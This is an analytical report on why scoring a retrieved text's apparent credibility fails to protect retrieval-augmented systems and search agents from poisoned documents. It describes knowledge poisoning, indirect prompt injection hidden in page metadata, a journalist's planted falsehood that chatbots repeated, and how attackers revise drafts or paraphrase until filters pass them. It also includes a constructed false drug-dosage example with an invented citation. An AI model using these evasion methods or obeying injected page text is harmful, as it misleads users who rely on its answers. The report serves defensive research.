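# Why judging a text's apparent credibility fails as a defense against adversarial inputs

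## What a credibility score is asked to do, and what the attacker controls

Credibility scoring is a proposed defense for AI systems that read text from untrusted sources. A language model reads a document and returns a number or label for how reliable it seems. The system then uses that score to decide how much weight to give the document. It may discard a page with a low score, or settle a disagreement between two pages in favour of the one with the higher score. The method is appealing because people make similar judgments when they set aside a ranting blog post for a sober report, and a model can do this for every page it reads.

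But some of those documents are written by an attacker who wants the system to get the answer wrong, so the attacker controls the text that the model rates.

### How a model comes to read a stranger's text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents fetched when a question is asked, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training, which goes out of date. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a database of texts, a retriever that searches the database, and the language model that writes the answer. The database might hold Wikipedia, news articles or a company's internal files. The retriever represents the question and each text as a list of numbers, computes how similar each text's list is to the question's, and passes the *k* most similar texts to the model, where *k* is a setting of the system. The model then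 uses those texts to answer the question. The similarity calculation doesn't measure whether a text is true, so a page that answers a question wrongly can be just as similar to the question as a page that answers it correctly.

A search agent does something similar over the open web, in several rounds. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model either sends more queries or stops and answers at each step. Every query returns a ranked list of results, each with an address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and, where available, the text of the page. The user gets the finished answer and no longer looks through the raw list, so no one notices if the top three results look odd.

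Models also read other people's text to grade it. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents LLM judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judging model, each C is a candidate text, and R is the result, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a choice of the best. The candidates are often answers from other models, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) also lists AI-assisted review among the uses, where the candidate may be a paper whose author badly wants a good grade. A model that scores credibility is an LLM judge, so whatever sways LLM judges in general is likely to matter for it too.

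### False content and hidden instructions

An attacker who can place text where one of these systems will find it has two quite different ways to use the opportunity.

One way to attack a system is to plant a poisoned document, which contains a false answer, where the system will retrieve it. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker can do this by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, or hosting a malicious website, and that an insider can do it in a company's private database. They also derive two conditions for the attack to succeed. The retriever must select the document for the attacker's target question, and the model, given the document, must produce the answer the attacker wants. A credibility score affects only the second condition, because the model rates the document after the retriever has selected it.

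The attacker can also give the model orders. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted party enters the same input as the application designer's instructions, and the model follows the untrusted party's instructions instead. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the attack indirect when it comes through a resource the model reads, such as a web page, rather than through the user's own typing. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority, because a web page's author is entitled to decide what the page contains but not to redefine the reader's task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed real websites and found about 70% of such instructions in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata.

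Injected instructions and false content call for different defenses. A system can in principle refuse every command in a retrieved page, because no such command is ever legitimate. But it retrieves pages for their factual statements, so it needs some way to decide which statements to accept, and credibility scoring is one way. From here on, this report therefore focuses on false content and discusses injected instructions only where the two overlap.

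Indirect prompt injection and knowledge poisoning overlap, and the literature separates them in different ways. NIST classifies knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the point at which the attacker first acts, so a planted document counts as knowledge poisoning even if it contains commands. For credibility scoring, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by what the planted text does to the model. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent may reject a planted instruction but still use fabricated evidence in its answer.

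A search agent can also go wrong when nobody has lied. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes agents that find accurate text about a related question and use its answer for the user's question without checking that the details match. Even a perfect detector of falsehoods or unreliable sources would pass such a page.

In February 2026, the journalist Thomas Germain published a plain lie on a personal website, a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters with himself in first place. In less than a day, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers in Google Search and ChatGPT were all repeating it, while Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, a reprint of Germain's BBC article. Some of the chatbots noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line stating that it was not satire, and dev.ua reports that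 they later seemed to take the page more seriously. This is one anecdote with no control, and the change may have had other causes, but the added line took little effort to write and was no truer than the rest of the page. Google and ChatGPT later stopped repeating the claim, as Gizmodo's *You can hack ChatGPT to become the world's best anything* describes. By then Google's answer mentioned a known misinformation case, which was information about the page that Germain had not put there.

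### What the attacker can and cannot set

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. For credibility scoring, it is useful to separate what a text's author writes from what someone else has to supply.

| The attacker chooses | The attacker does not freely choose |
|---|---|
| Wording, tone and hedging | The publisher's signing key, a secret that lets others check who issued a text |
| Citations and statistics | The date that a third party recorded for the text |
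| Headings, layout and format | Pages that other people wrote |
| Any author, journal or institution named in the text | The system's own logs of what it fetched and ran |

Everything in the left column can be a credibility cue, a feature of the text itself that readers take as a sign of reliability. The right column lists external signals, or the raw material for them.

The word "freely" matters because attackers can also steal keys, break into servers and pay for links, but each of these takes money or time or risks discovery. Changing "is" to "appears to be" takes only a few keystrokes. Published threat models differ slightly on what the attacker controls. In *ToxicRAG* (2026) the attacker can add a document to the collection but cannot delete or alter anyone else's, and cannot change the retriever, the answering model or the question. Chen and colleagues let the attacker publish pages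 but not change the search engine's ranking algorithm, and they treat Wikipedia and .gov and .edu sites as beyond the attacker's control. Zou and colleagues count Wikipedia edits among the attacker's options. Each assumption about Wikipedia is reasonable for some systems, and defenders have to find out which one fits their system.

Some signals seem to be outside the attacker's control but are not. A search engine displays the snippet under a result, but it may take the wording from a description that the page's owner supplied. An attacker can type any date at the top of an article, but does not write the date that an independent archive records when it first saves the page. A web address that sounds like a medical institute's shows little more than that someone registered it.

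### One dosage claim, written twice

A constructed example will be useful for the rest of the discussion. Take an invented drug, melvoridine, whose approved label sets a maximum of 40 mg a day for adults. An attacker wants a health assistant to answer 80 mg. Here is the claim as a forum post:

> 80 mg of melvoridine a day is the max for adults. Anyone who tells you different is wrong.

And here it is as a clinical summary:

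> The available evidence suggests a maximum daily dose of 80 mg of melvoridine in adults (Hartmann et al., 2023; n = 412), although individual tolerance may vary.

Both texts give the same wrong dose, and a patient who follows either one takes twice the safe amount. The second adds a hedge, a reference, a sample size and a calmer tone, all from the left-hand column of the table. Most readers would trust it more, but if anything it is worse, because the Hartmann trial it cites does not exist.

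### Rating a text and checking a claim

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) describes credibility assessment as detecting small signals and then combining them into one score. The signals include features of the content, such as emotional appeals, features of the context, such as the reputation of a web domain, and even the results of fact-checks. A score built on all of these would rest partly on evidence from outside the text. The defense discussed here is narrower because it computes the score from the text alone.

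Claim verification, unlike credibility scoring, starts from a statement and looks for evidence elsewhere. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues built an early large dataset for this task, described in *FEVER* (2018), with 185,445 claims that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who had not seen the original sentences then marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. The 2025 edition of AVeriTeC, a shared task for fact-checking systems, uses real-world claims and evidence from the web. It also has a verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025).

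A credibility score is a function *s*(*x*) of a text *x*, while a verdict is a function *v*(*c*, *E*) of the text's claim *c* and a body of evidence *E*. In the dosage example, rewriting the forum post as the clinical summary changes *x*, so the score may well change, but the verdict should not, because *c* and *E* are the same. If the label had allowed 80 mg, both texts would be correct on the dose as written. The verdict would change, but the score could not, because it depends only on the text.

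A good verifier also attends to different things than a credibility scorer does. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) instructs its models to use only the supplied evidence, to check numbers, units and qualifiers closely, and to answer that there is not enough evidence when that is the case. Given the melvoridine label as evidence, the verifier only has to compare 80 with 40, and it can abstain if it has no relevant evidence. A credibility scorer can still rate the clinical summary highly even if nobody has ever studied the drug.

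Verification has limits too. It needs evidence, and for a new or obscure claim there may be none. When the evidence comes from the web, the attacker may have written some of it. Srba and colleagues argue that credibility signals are especially useful where nobody can easily establish whether a statement is true. This seems sensible for sorting texts by ordinary authors, since careful people tend to write carefully. Srba and colleagues also stress that non-credible content need not be false. For security, it matters more that a false text can have every mark of credibility, because an attacker has a reason to produce such texts.

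### Static and adaptive attackers

How much reason an attacker has to make a text look credible depends on what they know about the defense. A static attacker writes without regard to the defense and might produce something like the forum post, which a credibility score could well catch. An adaptive attacker knows the defense, or can query it, and revises the text until it passes. If the forum post is rejected, this attacker rewrites it as the clinical summary.

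Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only an adaptive attacker gives a defense a fair test, and they allow that attacker a large budget. They separate three levels of access: the attacker may know the model's internal workings completely, see the scores the model assigns to its possible outputs, or see only the final output. Even an attacker who sees only the final output can learn about a credibility filter, since finding the false dose in the system's answer shows that the draft got through. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know a system's design, and they generally do not rely on keeping the design secret to protect the system.

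Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the system gives the attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question, while Chen and colleagues require a final answer that recommends the attacker's target, such as a particular product. Chen and colleagues also assume that the search engine has already returned at least one of the attacker's pages, so their rate doesn't measure how often an attacker on the open web would get that far. Rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

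A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate by rejecting everything. This would show up as a high rate of false rejection, the share of honest texts that the defense throws out or marks down. (Chen and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for an answer that denies a legitimate product or service along with the fake one.) In the melvoridine case, the honest text might be a pharmacist's blunt reply on the same forum, "No. 40 mg. Read the label," which is correct but cites no study.

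## How credibility-scoring defenses work

A credibility-scoring defense scores the retrieved documents before the language model answers, then uses the scores to change how the model uses those documents. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes this last step as Combine(*L*, *x*, *D*, *S*), where *L* is the language model, *x* the user's question, *D* the retrieved documents and *S* their scores. It defines a score as the probability that a document contains no misinformation.

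Much of the research concerns Combine, the step that uses a score once there is one. Deng and colleagues state that they assume good scores are available. Researchers therefore often test a method with ideal scores, giving a low score to the documents they planted and a high score to everything else. Such a test measures how well a model can use correct scores, but not whether the defense would work in practice, because a system that could already identify the false documents could delete them.

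The simplest version of Combine deletes every document that scores below a threshold. An imperfect scorer will sometimes delete the one document the model needs, so most of the methods described here try to improve on this approach.

### Labels in the prompt

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) keeps every document and adds a credibility label to each. Ordinary RAG computes *y* = LM([*x*, *D*]), where *y* is the answer and the square brackets join the question *x* and the documents *D* into one text. Credibility-aware Generation (CAG) computes *y* = LM([*x*, {[*c*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ]}]), where *c*ᵢ is the label of document *d*ᵢ and can be high, medium or low. In the dosage example from the previous section, the model would read the words "low credibility" just before the forum post.

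Pan and colleagues found that the smaller open models they tested made little use of credibility labels when these were only added to the prompt, though the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT did better. They therefore trained models to use the labels. They took existing question-answering datasets and labeled each document according to the retriever's relevance rating. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labeled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to both the content and the credibility of the documents. Finally, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral-7B on these explanations.

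For their test questions they used a fuller rule:

Cred = min(max(*R* − ⌊*T*/threshold⌋, 1), *S*)

In this formula, *R* is the document's relevance level, *T* is the time between its publication and the question, and *S* is the reliability of its source. The relevance level drops by one each time the document's age passes another multiple of the threshold. The final label is the lower of this adjusted level and the source's reliability, so a relevant, recent article from an unreliable source gets a low label.

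One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with three fake articles for every real one. LLaMA-2-7B answered 17.9% correctly without credibility labels and 21.3% with labels in the prompt, while the trained CAG-7B reached 44.2%. The CAG version built on Mistral-7B reached 61.3%, compared with 20.4% for undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct. Training alone explains part of the improvement, because a LLaMA-2-7B trained on the same data without labels got about a third of the questions right.

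These labels were ideal because Pan and colleagues marked every article they had generated as coming from an unreliable source, without asking a model to judge it. They did compare perfect and imperfect labels for relevance. On three ordinary question-answering datasets, CAG-7B gained 14.4 percentage points on average when perfect labels replaced the retriever's own. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions with many distracting passages, its score rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. These labels rated relevance rather than truth, but the result shows how much a model trained to follow labels depends on the labels being right. Presumably it would follow a wrong "high" label on the clinical summary just as closely.

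### Scores that change attention

CrAM (Credibility-aware Attention Modification) needs no such training. It intervenes inside the model while the model processes text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, components called attention heads divide a fixed amount of weight among the input tokens. These weights determine how much each input token contributes to what the model computes next. Llama3-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

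CrAM first rescales the scores of the retrieved documents so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A token *k* in document *i* gets

s̄ₖ = (*s*ᵢ − min *S*) / (max *S* − min *S*)

and tokens outside the documents, such as those of the question, get 1. In each selected head, CrAM multiplies the attention weights by these values and then rescales them so that they again add up to one.

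Suppose a scorer gives the official melvoridine label 8, the attacker's clinical summary 9 and the pharmacist's blunt reply 4. The rescaled values are 0.8, 1 and 0. A head that had put 30% of its attention on each document and 10% on the question now puts 37.5% on the label, 46.9% on the false summary, none on the pharmacist's reply and 15.6% on the question. Only relative scores matter, and the selected heads give no attention to the lowest-rated document, even if every document is honest.

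Deng and colleagues choose the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To measure a head's contribution, they take a question whose documents include one known false text and record the probability *P*₀ that the model gives the false answer. They then apply the reweighting to that head alone, with a score of 0 for the false text and 1 for the rest, and record the new probability *P*₁. The head's contribution is *P*₀ − *P*₁, averaged over 100 questions. They rank the heads by this average and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top ones to modify. The selection matters because most heads contribute almost nothing to the error. When Deng and colleagues modified every head, Llama3-8B's accuracy on one dataset fell from 36.9% to 22.4%.

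The CrAM experiments used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, which collects real search queries, and TriviaQA. For each question, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one false article, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. With ideal credibility scores, CrAM raised accuracy by 19 to 32 percentage points over the undefended system across Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B.

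In some cases the model did better with the false article than with four clean passages alone. Deng and colleagues suspected that the false articles were leaking the right answer, since many named it in order to deny it. When they blanked out the correct answers, most of this advantage disappeared, but most of the improvement over the undefended system remained.

### Scores on single facts

A document can be mostly true and wrong on one point, so *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single facts instead of whole documents. The method is for questions that require several steps. One example asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, Walt Disney allowed the University of Oregon to use as its mascot. A planted document claims that the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

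ReliableRAG first has a model break every document into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934). An evaluator model then considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation between them holds, and gives the triple a credibility score *η* from 0 to 10. For each query the system computes

*R* = *α*Φ + (1 − *α*)*η*

where Φ is the similarity between the triple and the query. Jiang and colleagues set *α* to 0.4 after trying several values, so credibility gets the larger weight. They chose that value using ideal scores, however, and a noisier score may deserve less weight.

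The system then gives another model the highest-scoring triples as a list of lettered options, with an extra option to stop. Each triple it picks extends a chain of reasoning, and each new query consists of the question plus the chain so far. The system keeps several chains at once and ranks them by the product of the probabilities of their choices. At the end, the answering model receives either the triples or the documents they came from.

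Breaking a text into triples has the useful side effect of removing most of its style. Both versions of the melvoridine claim would reduce to something like (melvoridine, maximum daily dose, 80 mg), with no hedge or sample size to make the claim seem more credible. But the evaluator then needs the correct dose to judge the claim, and for an obscure drug it may have nothing to check against.

### Checking documents against the model's memory

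*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also relies on information a model learned in training. It first filters documents by similarity, not credibility. Attackers often generate several poisoned documents from the same prompt, which makes them very similar, so TrustRAG divides the retrieved documents into two groups by similarity and discards a group that is suspiciously uniform. It also checks word overlap to avoid discarding a group that mixes legitimate documents with a single poisoned one.

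In the next stage, the model writes out information about the question from its training before it consults the documents. It then compares this with the retrieved texts, groups the information that agrees, removes what it classifies as malicious or irrelevant, and selects whether to answer from its training or from the documents. The model's own assessment takes the place of a numerical score for each document.

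In tests on Natural Questions with one poisoned document per question from the PoisonedRAG attack, TrustRAG cut the attack success rate from 73% to 9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39% to 4% for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 26% to 82% for Llama and from 56% to 83% for GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came from the self-assessment, since the similarity filter alone cut Llama's attack success rate only to 50%.

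These are large gains, but the models could answer most of the questions without any documents. Llama-3.1-8B got 70% right from memory and GPT-4o got 76%. Even when all the retrieved documents were poisoned, Llama with TrustRAG answered 83% correctly, and those answers almost certainly came from its memory. Mistral-Nemo-12B reached 67% under attack, slightly less than the 70% it got without retrieval. A comparison with memory offers much less protection on facts the model never learned or that have since changed, which are the facts for which a system most needs retrieval. If regulators lowered a drug's maximum dose last month, the model's memory would match the old label.

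### Several signals in one index

Some newer systems combine several measurements into one number. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) computes a Trust Index,

*T* = 0.40*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*)

*F* measures how well the generated answer and the retrieved text support each other, using a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another. *C* measures agreement among the documents, and *P* is a heuristic estimate of the probability of poisoning. The system trusts an output if *T* is at least 0.5. The weights are set by hand.

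If *F* and *C* are both 1 and the system rates poisoning as certain (*P* = 1), *T* is still 0.75. To correct this, *Trustworthy RAG* multiplies the index by a factor that shrinks as the estimated contamination rises. This helps only when the heuristics detect the poison. A well-written false document that the model repeats faithfully can score high on *F*, which also varies with how the model phrases its answer.

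*TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives more weight to where a document came from. Its trust score is 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance, and it drops documents that score below 0.35. Provenance is 1.0 for sources on an approved list and 0.5 for unknown ones. A document tagged as coming from an approved source therefore scores at least 0.45 and is always kept, even if an attacker forged the tag.

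In the experiments, poisoned documents carried the tag POISONED, which set their provenance score to 0.1. This is another idealized label, since no attacker would supply it. Even the tag doesn't guarantee rejection, because a tagged document with perfect consistency and relevance would score 0.595 overall.

The approved list is an external signal, as search rank or a count of links would be. *TrustRAG* (2026), which is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' method of the same name, also uses an external signal. Its validators vote to rate each document, and a blockchain stores the result. An index that combines external signals with a text score can resist attacks better than the text score alone, but the improvement may come from the inputs that the attacker didn't write.

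### How much of the gain survives real scores

CrAM and ReliableRAG show most clearly what happens when a model has to produce the scores, because both test ideal scores as well as model-generated ones. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama3-8B, with one false document per question. The last column shows how much of the improvement over the undefended system remains when model-generated scores replace ideal ones.

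| Method and dataset | No defense | Ideal scores | Model-generated scores | Gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrAM, Natural Questions | 16.0 | 36.9 | 30.7 | 70% |
| CrAM, TriviaQA | 36.8 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 92% |
| ReliableRAG, HotPotQA | 19.3 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 62% |
| ReliableRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12.5 | 45.4 | 29.9 | 53% |
| ReliableRAG, MuSiQue | 3.3 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 63% |

The CrAM scores came from GPT-3.5 and the ReliableRAG scores from GLM-4-Flash, a small model. The ReliableRAG rows are for the version that passes triples to the answering model.

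CrAM loses a modest part of its gain when it uses real scores. With the other two answering models, it kept between 61% and 68% of the gain on Natural Questions and 88% or more on TriviaQA. It was only 1.4 to 4.5 points better than deleting the documents that GPT-3.5 rated poorly, so most of the benefit came from the scorer and not from CrAM's use of attention. When Jiang and colleagues ran CrAM on their own harder questions with GLM-4-Flash's scores, it kept less than half of the gain on HotPotQA and under a third on MuSiQue.

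ReliableRAG does several things besides scoring, so its results don't measure the effect of scoring alone. Jiang and colleagues also ran it without the evaluation step, and it still got 37.8%, 30.1% and 17.2% on the three datasets. Adding GLM-4-Flash's scores raised the results by 2.5 points on HotPotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue, but not at all on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from breaking the documents into facts and chaining them together. The scores helped more, by 8 to 9 points, in the version that passes whole documents to the answering model, though that version started from a much lower base.

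A better scorer improves accuracy substantially. In a simplified form of ReliableRAG without the reasoning chains, accuracy on HotPotQA was 29.5% with no credibility scores, 34.4% with scores from GLM-4-Flash, 38.4% with Mistral-Small-24B, 41.3% with Qwen3.5-35B and 47.5% with ideal scores. The best of these scorers achieved about two thirds of the gain from ideal scores on HotPotQA and about nine tenths on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Qwen3.5-35B is small by the standards of late 2026, so a frontier model would probably get closer to the ideal result on these documents.

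Deng and colleagues report an AUC of 0.801 for GPT-3.5 as a credibility scorer, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen true document above a randomly chosen false one about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. GLM-4-Flash reached 0.86 on whole documents but only 0.67 on triples, where 0.5 would be guessing. Jiang and colleagues point out that false documents also contain true facts, which a good evaluator should rate highly, and this lowers the AUC on triples. The evaluator may also have relied partly on how the documents were written, which it could no longer do when given only the bare facts.

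### Who wrote the false documents

Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question, its correct answer and a wrong one, and asked it for a short CNN-style news piece supporting the wrong answer. They then had GPT-3.5 score the results. Jiang and colleagues used the same approach, with GLM-4-Flash as both writer and scorer. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Qwen write fake articles, some styled as news reports and others as Twitter posts. None of the three teams gave the writing model a score or had it revise a low-scoring text, so they tested only static attackers.

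In CrAM's tests, the true documents were Wikipedia passages and the false ones were news stories, so a scorer could have separated some of them by genre alone. GPT-3.5 was also prompted to judge authenticity from its own knowledge, and much of its success may reflect facts it remembered. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which matters because an attacker can easily imitate an encyclopedic style but can't change what the scorer remembers.

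Zhou and colleagues describe one of their TrustRAG tests as adaptive. They used more varied prompts to make the poisoned documents less alike, and they compared documents with and without the text of the question at the top. Attack success against Mistral-Nemo-12B stayed at or below 14%, which is good evidence that the defense doesn't depend on the poisoned documents being near-copies of one another. But nobody rewrote a document after TrustRAG had rejected it, as an adaptive attacker would. The later discussion of repairs covers tests that allow such revision.

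These methods do well against errors that nobody aimed at the system. In an earlier version of *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Reddit posts containing real factual mistakes. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 27.3% to 72.2%, and the share of answers that repeated the error fell from 43.8% to 11.9%. TrustRAG also raised accuracy on clean documents for both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, on all three datasets, although answering took about twice as long.

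CAG also helps with pages that are merely out of date. On 321 questions about changing news, where most of the retrieved documents were irrelevant or outdated, CAG-7B answered 82.6% correctly, compared with 43.3% for the undefended LLaMA-2-7B and 59.2% for the same model trained without labels. The labels were based on relevance and publication date, and they worked because publishers normally leave the original date on an old article.

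## Why a signal that costs nothing to copy stops separating honest from false texts

The tests of CAG, CrAM and ReliableRAG used false documents whose writers did not try to raise the credibility score. An attacker who does try changes the statistics that the score depends on. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters, whichever model does the scoring.

### What a cue is worth

A credibility cue is informative only if honest and forged texts differ in how often they contain it. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio,

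LR = P(cue | honest) / P(cue | forged)

which divides the share of honest texts that have the cue by the share of forged texts that have it. By Bayes' theorem, a reader who sees the cue should multiply the odds that the text is honest by this ratio.

The melvoridine summary gives a sample size. Suppose 60% of honest texts about drug doses do this, and 10% of forged ones. Honest texts are then 6 times as likely to give a sample size, so seeing one raises the odds that a text is honest from 3:1 to 18:1. If forgers start giving a sample size in 60% of their texts, the ratio falls to 1 and the odds stay at 3:1. If they give one in 90%, the ratio falls to 0.67 and a sample size becomes a mild reason for suspicion. A scorer trained on older texts would still count it in the text's favour.

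Something similar has happened in science without any attackers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed datasets including 2.1 million preprints and found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between writing complexity and paper quality.

### The arithmetic of a filter

The same reasoning applies to a whole credibility score if we treat "passed the filter" as the cue. Suppose a system retrieves 10,000 documents, 1% of them poisoned, and its filter passes 90% of honest documents. The filter passes 20% of false documents by careless authors, but 95% of false documents that an attacker has revised.

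| Situation | Honest documents that pass | Poisoned documents that pass | Poisoned share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9,900 | 100 | 1.00% |
| Filter, careless attacker | 8,910 | 20 | 0.22% |
| Filter, attacker who revises | 8,910 | 95 | 1.05% |

The filter removes most of the poisoned texts when attackers are careless. But if they revise their texts, the poisoned share ends up slightly higher than with no filter, because forged texts now pass more often than honest ones. The system also loses 990 honest documents, a tenth of the total.

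Even in the good case, about 93% of the documents the filter rejects are honest, because honest documents are so much more common. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes the same effect for detectors of AI-written essays. If a detector is right about 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones, but only 1% of essays come from an AI, only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written.

The 1% figure is an average, but attackers usually target particular questions. If one of the five documents retrieved for the melvoridine question is poisoned, as in CrAM's tests, the filter cuts the expected poisoned share from 20% to about 5% when the attacker is careless, but raises it to about 21% when the attacker revises the text.

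An attacker doesn't need much skill to reach a high pass rate, only enough drafts. If each draft has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With eleven drafts, it exceeds the 90% pass rate of honest documents. A stricter filter that passes only 5% of careless drafts raises the number needed to 45, which is still little work for a language model. Real drafts aren't independent, since ten versions of the same bad text may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from each rejection can do better than chance. The calculation assumes that the attacker can find out which drafts pass, either by querying the system or by testing them on a similar scorer.

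### A limit on every text-only detector

Even the best scorer is limited in how well it can separate honest texts from forged ones. Let *H* be the probability distribution of honest texts and *F* that of forged texts. The total variation distance, TV(*H*, *F*), is the largest difference, over all sets of texts *A*, between the probability that a forged text is in *A* and the probability that an honest text is in *A*. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

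A detector in effect picks a set *A* of texts to flag. Its true-positive rate is *F*(*A*), the share of forged texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is *H*(*A*), the share of honest texts it flags by mistake. Therefore

true-positive rate − false-positive rate = *F*(*A*) − *H*(*A*) ≤ TV(*H*, *F*)

because no single set can have a larger difference than the largest one. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses a slightly more general version that also covers detectors that flag texts at random with some probability.

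Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that catching 90% of the target texts while flagging only 1% of the others requires a total variation (TV) distance of at least 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. They studied AI-written text, but the result holds for any two distributions. When honest and forged texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, as Schnell shows. A larger model or a better prompt can bring a scorer's error closer to this minimum but not below it.

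In the filter example, the filter rejects 80% of careless false texts and 10% of honest ones, so the two distributions must be at least 0.7 apart. After the attacker revises the false texts, the filter rejects only 5% of them and still rejects 10% of honest ones. The texts may still be separable, since a different detector might pick up something the attacker missed. But the attacker could then revise against that detector too, and the limit on how well any detector can separate the texts drops as false texts come to resemble honest ones.

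Sadasivan and colleagues showed that rewording alone can hide most watermarked text from a detector. They used OPT models to generate news-style passages of about 300 tokens with a watermark (a statistical pattern in the choice of words), then ran them repeatedly through a paraphrasing model. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, while human raters gave about 70% of the paraphrases high marks for preserving the content. The paraphrasing hid machine authorship rather than a falsehood, but the method of changing the wording while keeping the message is the same in both cases.

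The limit is harder to apply to credibility scores because a text includes its claim. If every honest text about melvoridine gives a dose of 40 mg and every false one gives 80 mg, the two distributions never overlap and their total variation distance is 1, however well the attacker copies the style. But a scorer can use that difference only if it knows the right dose. Otherwise it has to rely on the cues, and the attacker can bring the distance between the cues in honest and forged texts close to zero.

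The limit also depends on how much text the detector sees. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that small differences add up over many samples. Garland estimates that a distance of *δ* requires roughly 1/*δ*² independent samples, so a distance of 0.1 would take about a hundred texts. A system that judges a whole website could benefit from this, but an attacker can respond by putting each page on a different site.

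### When a signal is worth faking

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) examined when a signal remains informative even though some senders would like to fake it. He studied employers who can't observe how productive an applicant is, and distinguished signals, which applicants can change (such as education), from indices, which they can't (such as age). He argued that a signal can distinguish good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less.

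His main example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets 2 − *y*\* by studying and 1 by not studying, so studying isn't worth it if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *y*\*/2 by studying, so studying is worth it if *y*\* is below 2. The signal therefore separates the groups when 1 < *y*\* < 2.

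If *y*\* is 1.5, a less productive worker who studies ends up with 0.5, while a more productive one ends up with 1.25. Now suppose a new technology lets everyone study at the lower cost. Both groups then get 1.25 by studying, so everyone studies, and the employer learns nothing from a diploma.

More generally, if being believed is worth *B*, a signal separates the two types when

cost to honest senders < *B* < cost to dishonest senders

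A hedge or an invented reference takes an attacker almost no effort, so the right-hand inequality fails. The left-hand one can fail too, because an honest writer may value being believed less than an attacker does. The pharmacist on the forum gains nothing if a health assistant trusts the reply and so, unlike the attacker, has no reason to spend even five minutes finding a citation.

In game theory, "cheap talk" means non-binding messages that cost nothing to send. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and receiver want similar enough things, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in summarising earlier theory, but it also allows outcomes in which messages carry no information. This fits the earlier observation that credibility cues help sort texts by ordinary authors. A careful author who writes "may" usually wants readers to know that the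 evidence is uncertain, whereas an attacker only wants them to believe the claim.

Language models respond to these incentives too. *Verification Required* (2026) had models, including those it labels kimi-k2t and gem-3fpr, act as senders and receivers in persuasion games. Senders fabricated and exaggerated much more when lying no longer reduced their payoff. Receivers judged best when they could verify statements and worst when messages were cheap talk.

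### What cheap fluent text changed

Good prose used to take time and skill, so it gave readers evidence about the writer. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that polish was once a signal in Spence's sense, separating competent writers from others, and that language models have turned it into cheap talk.

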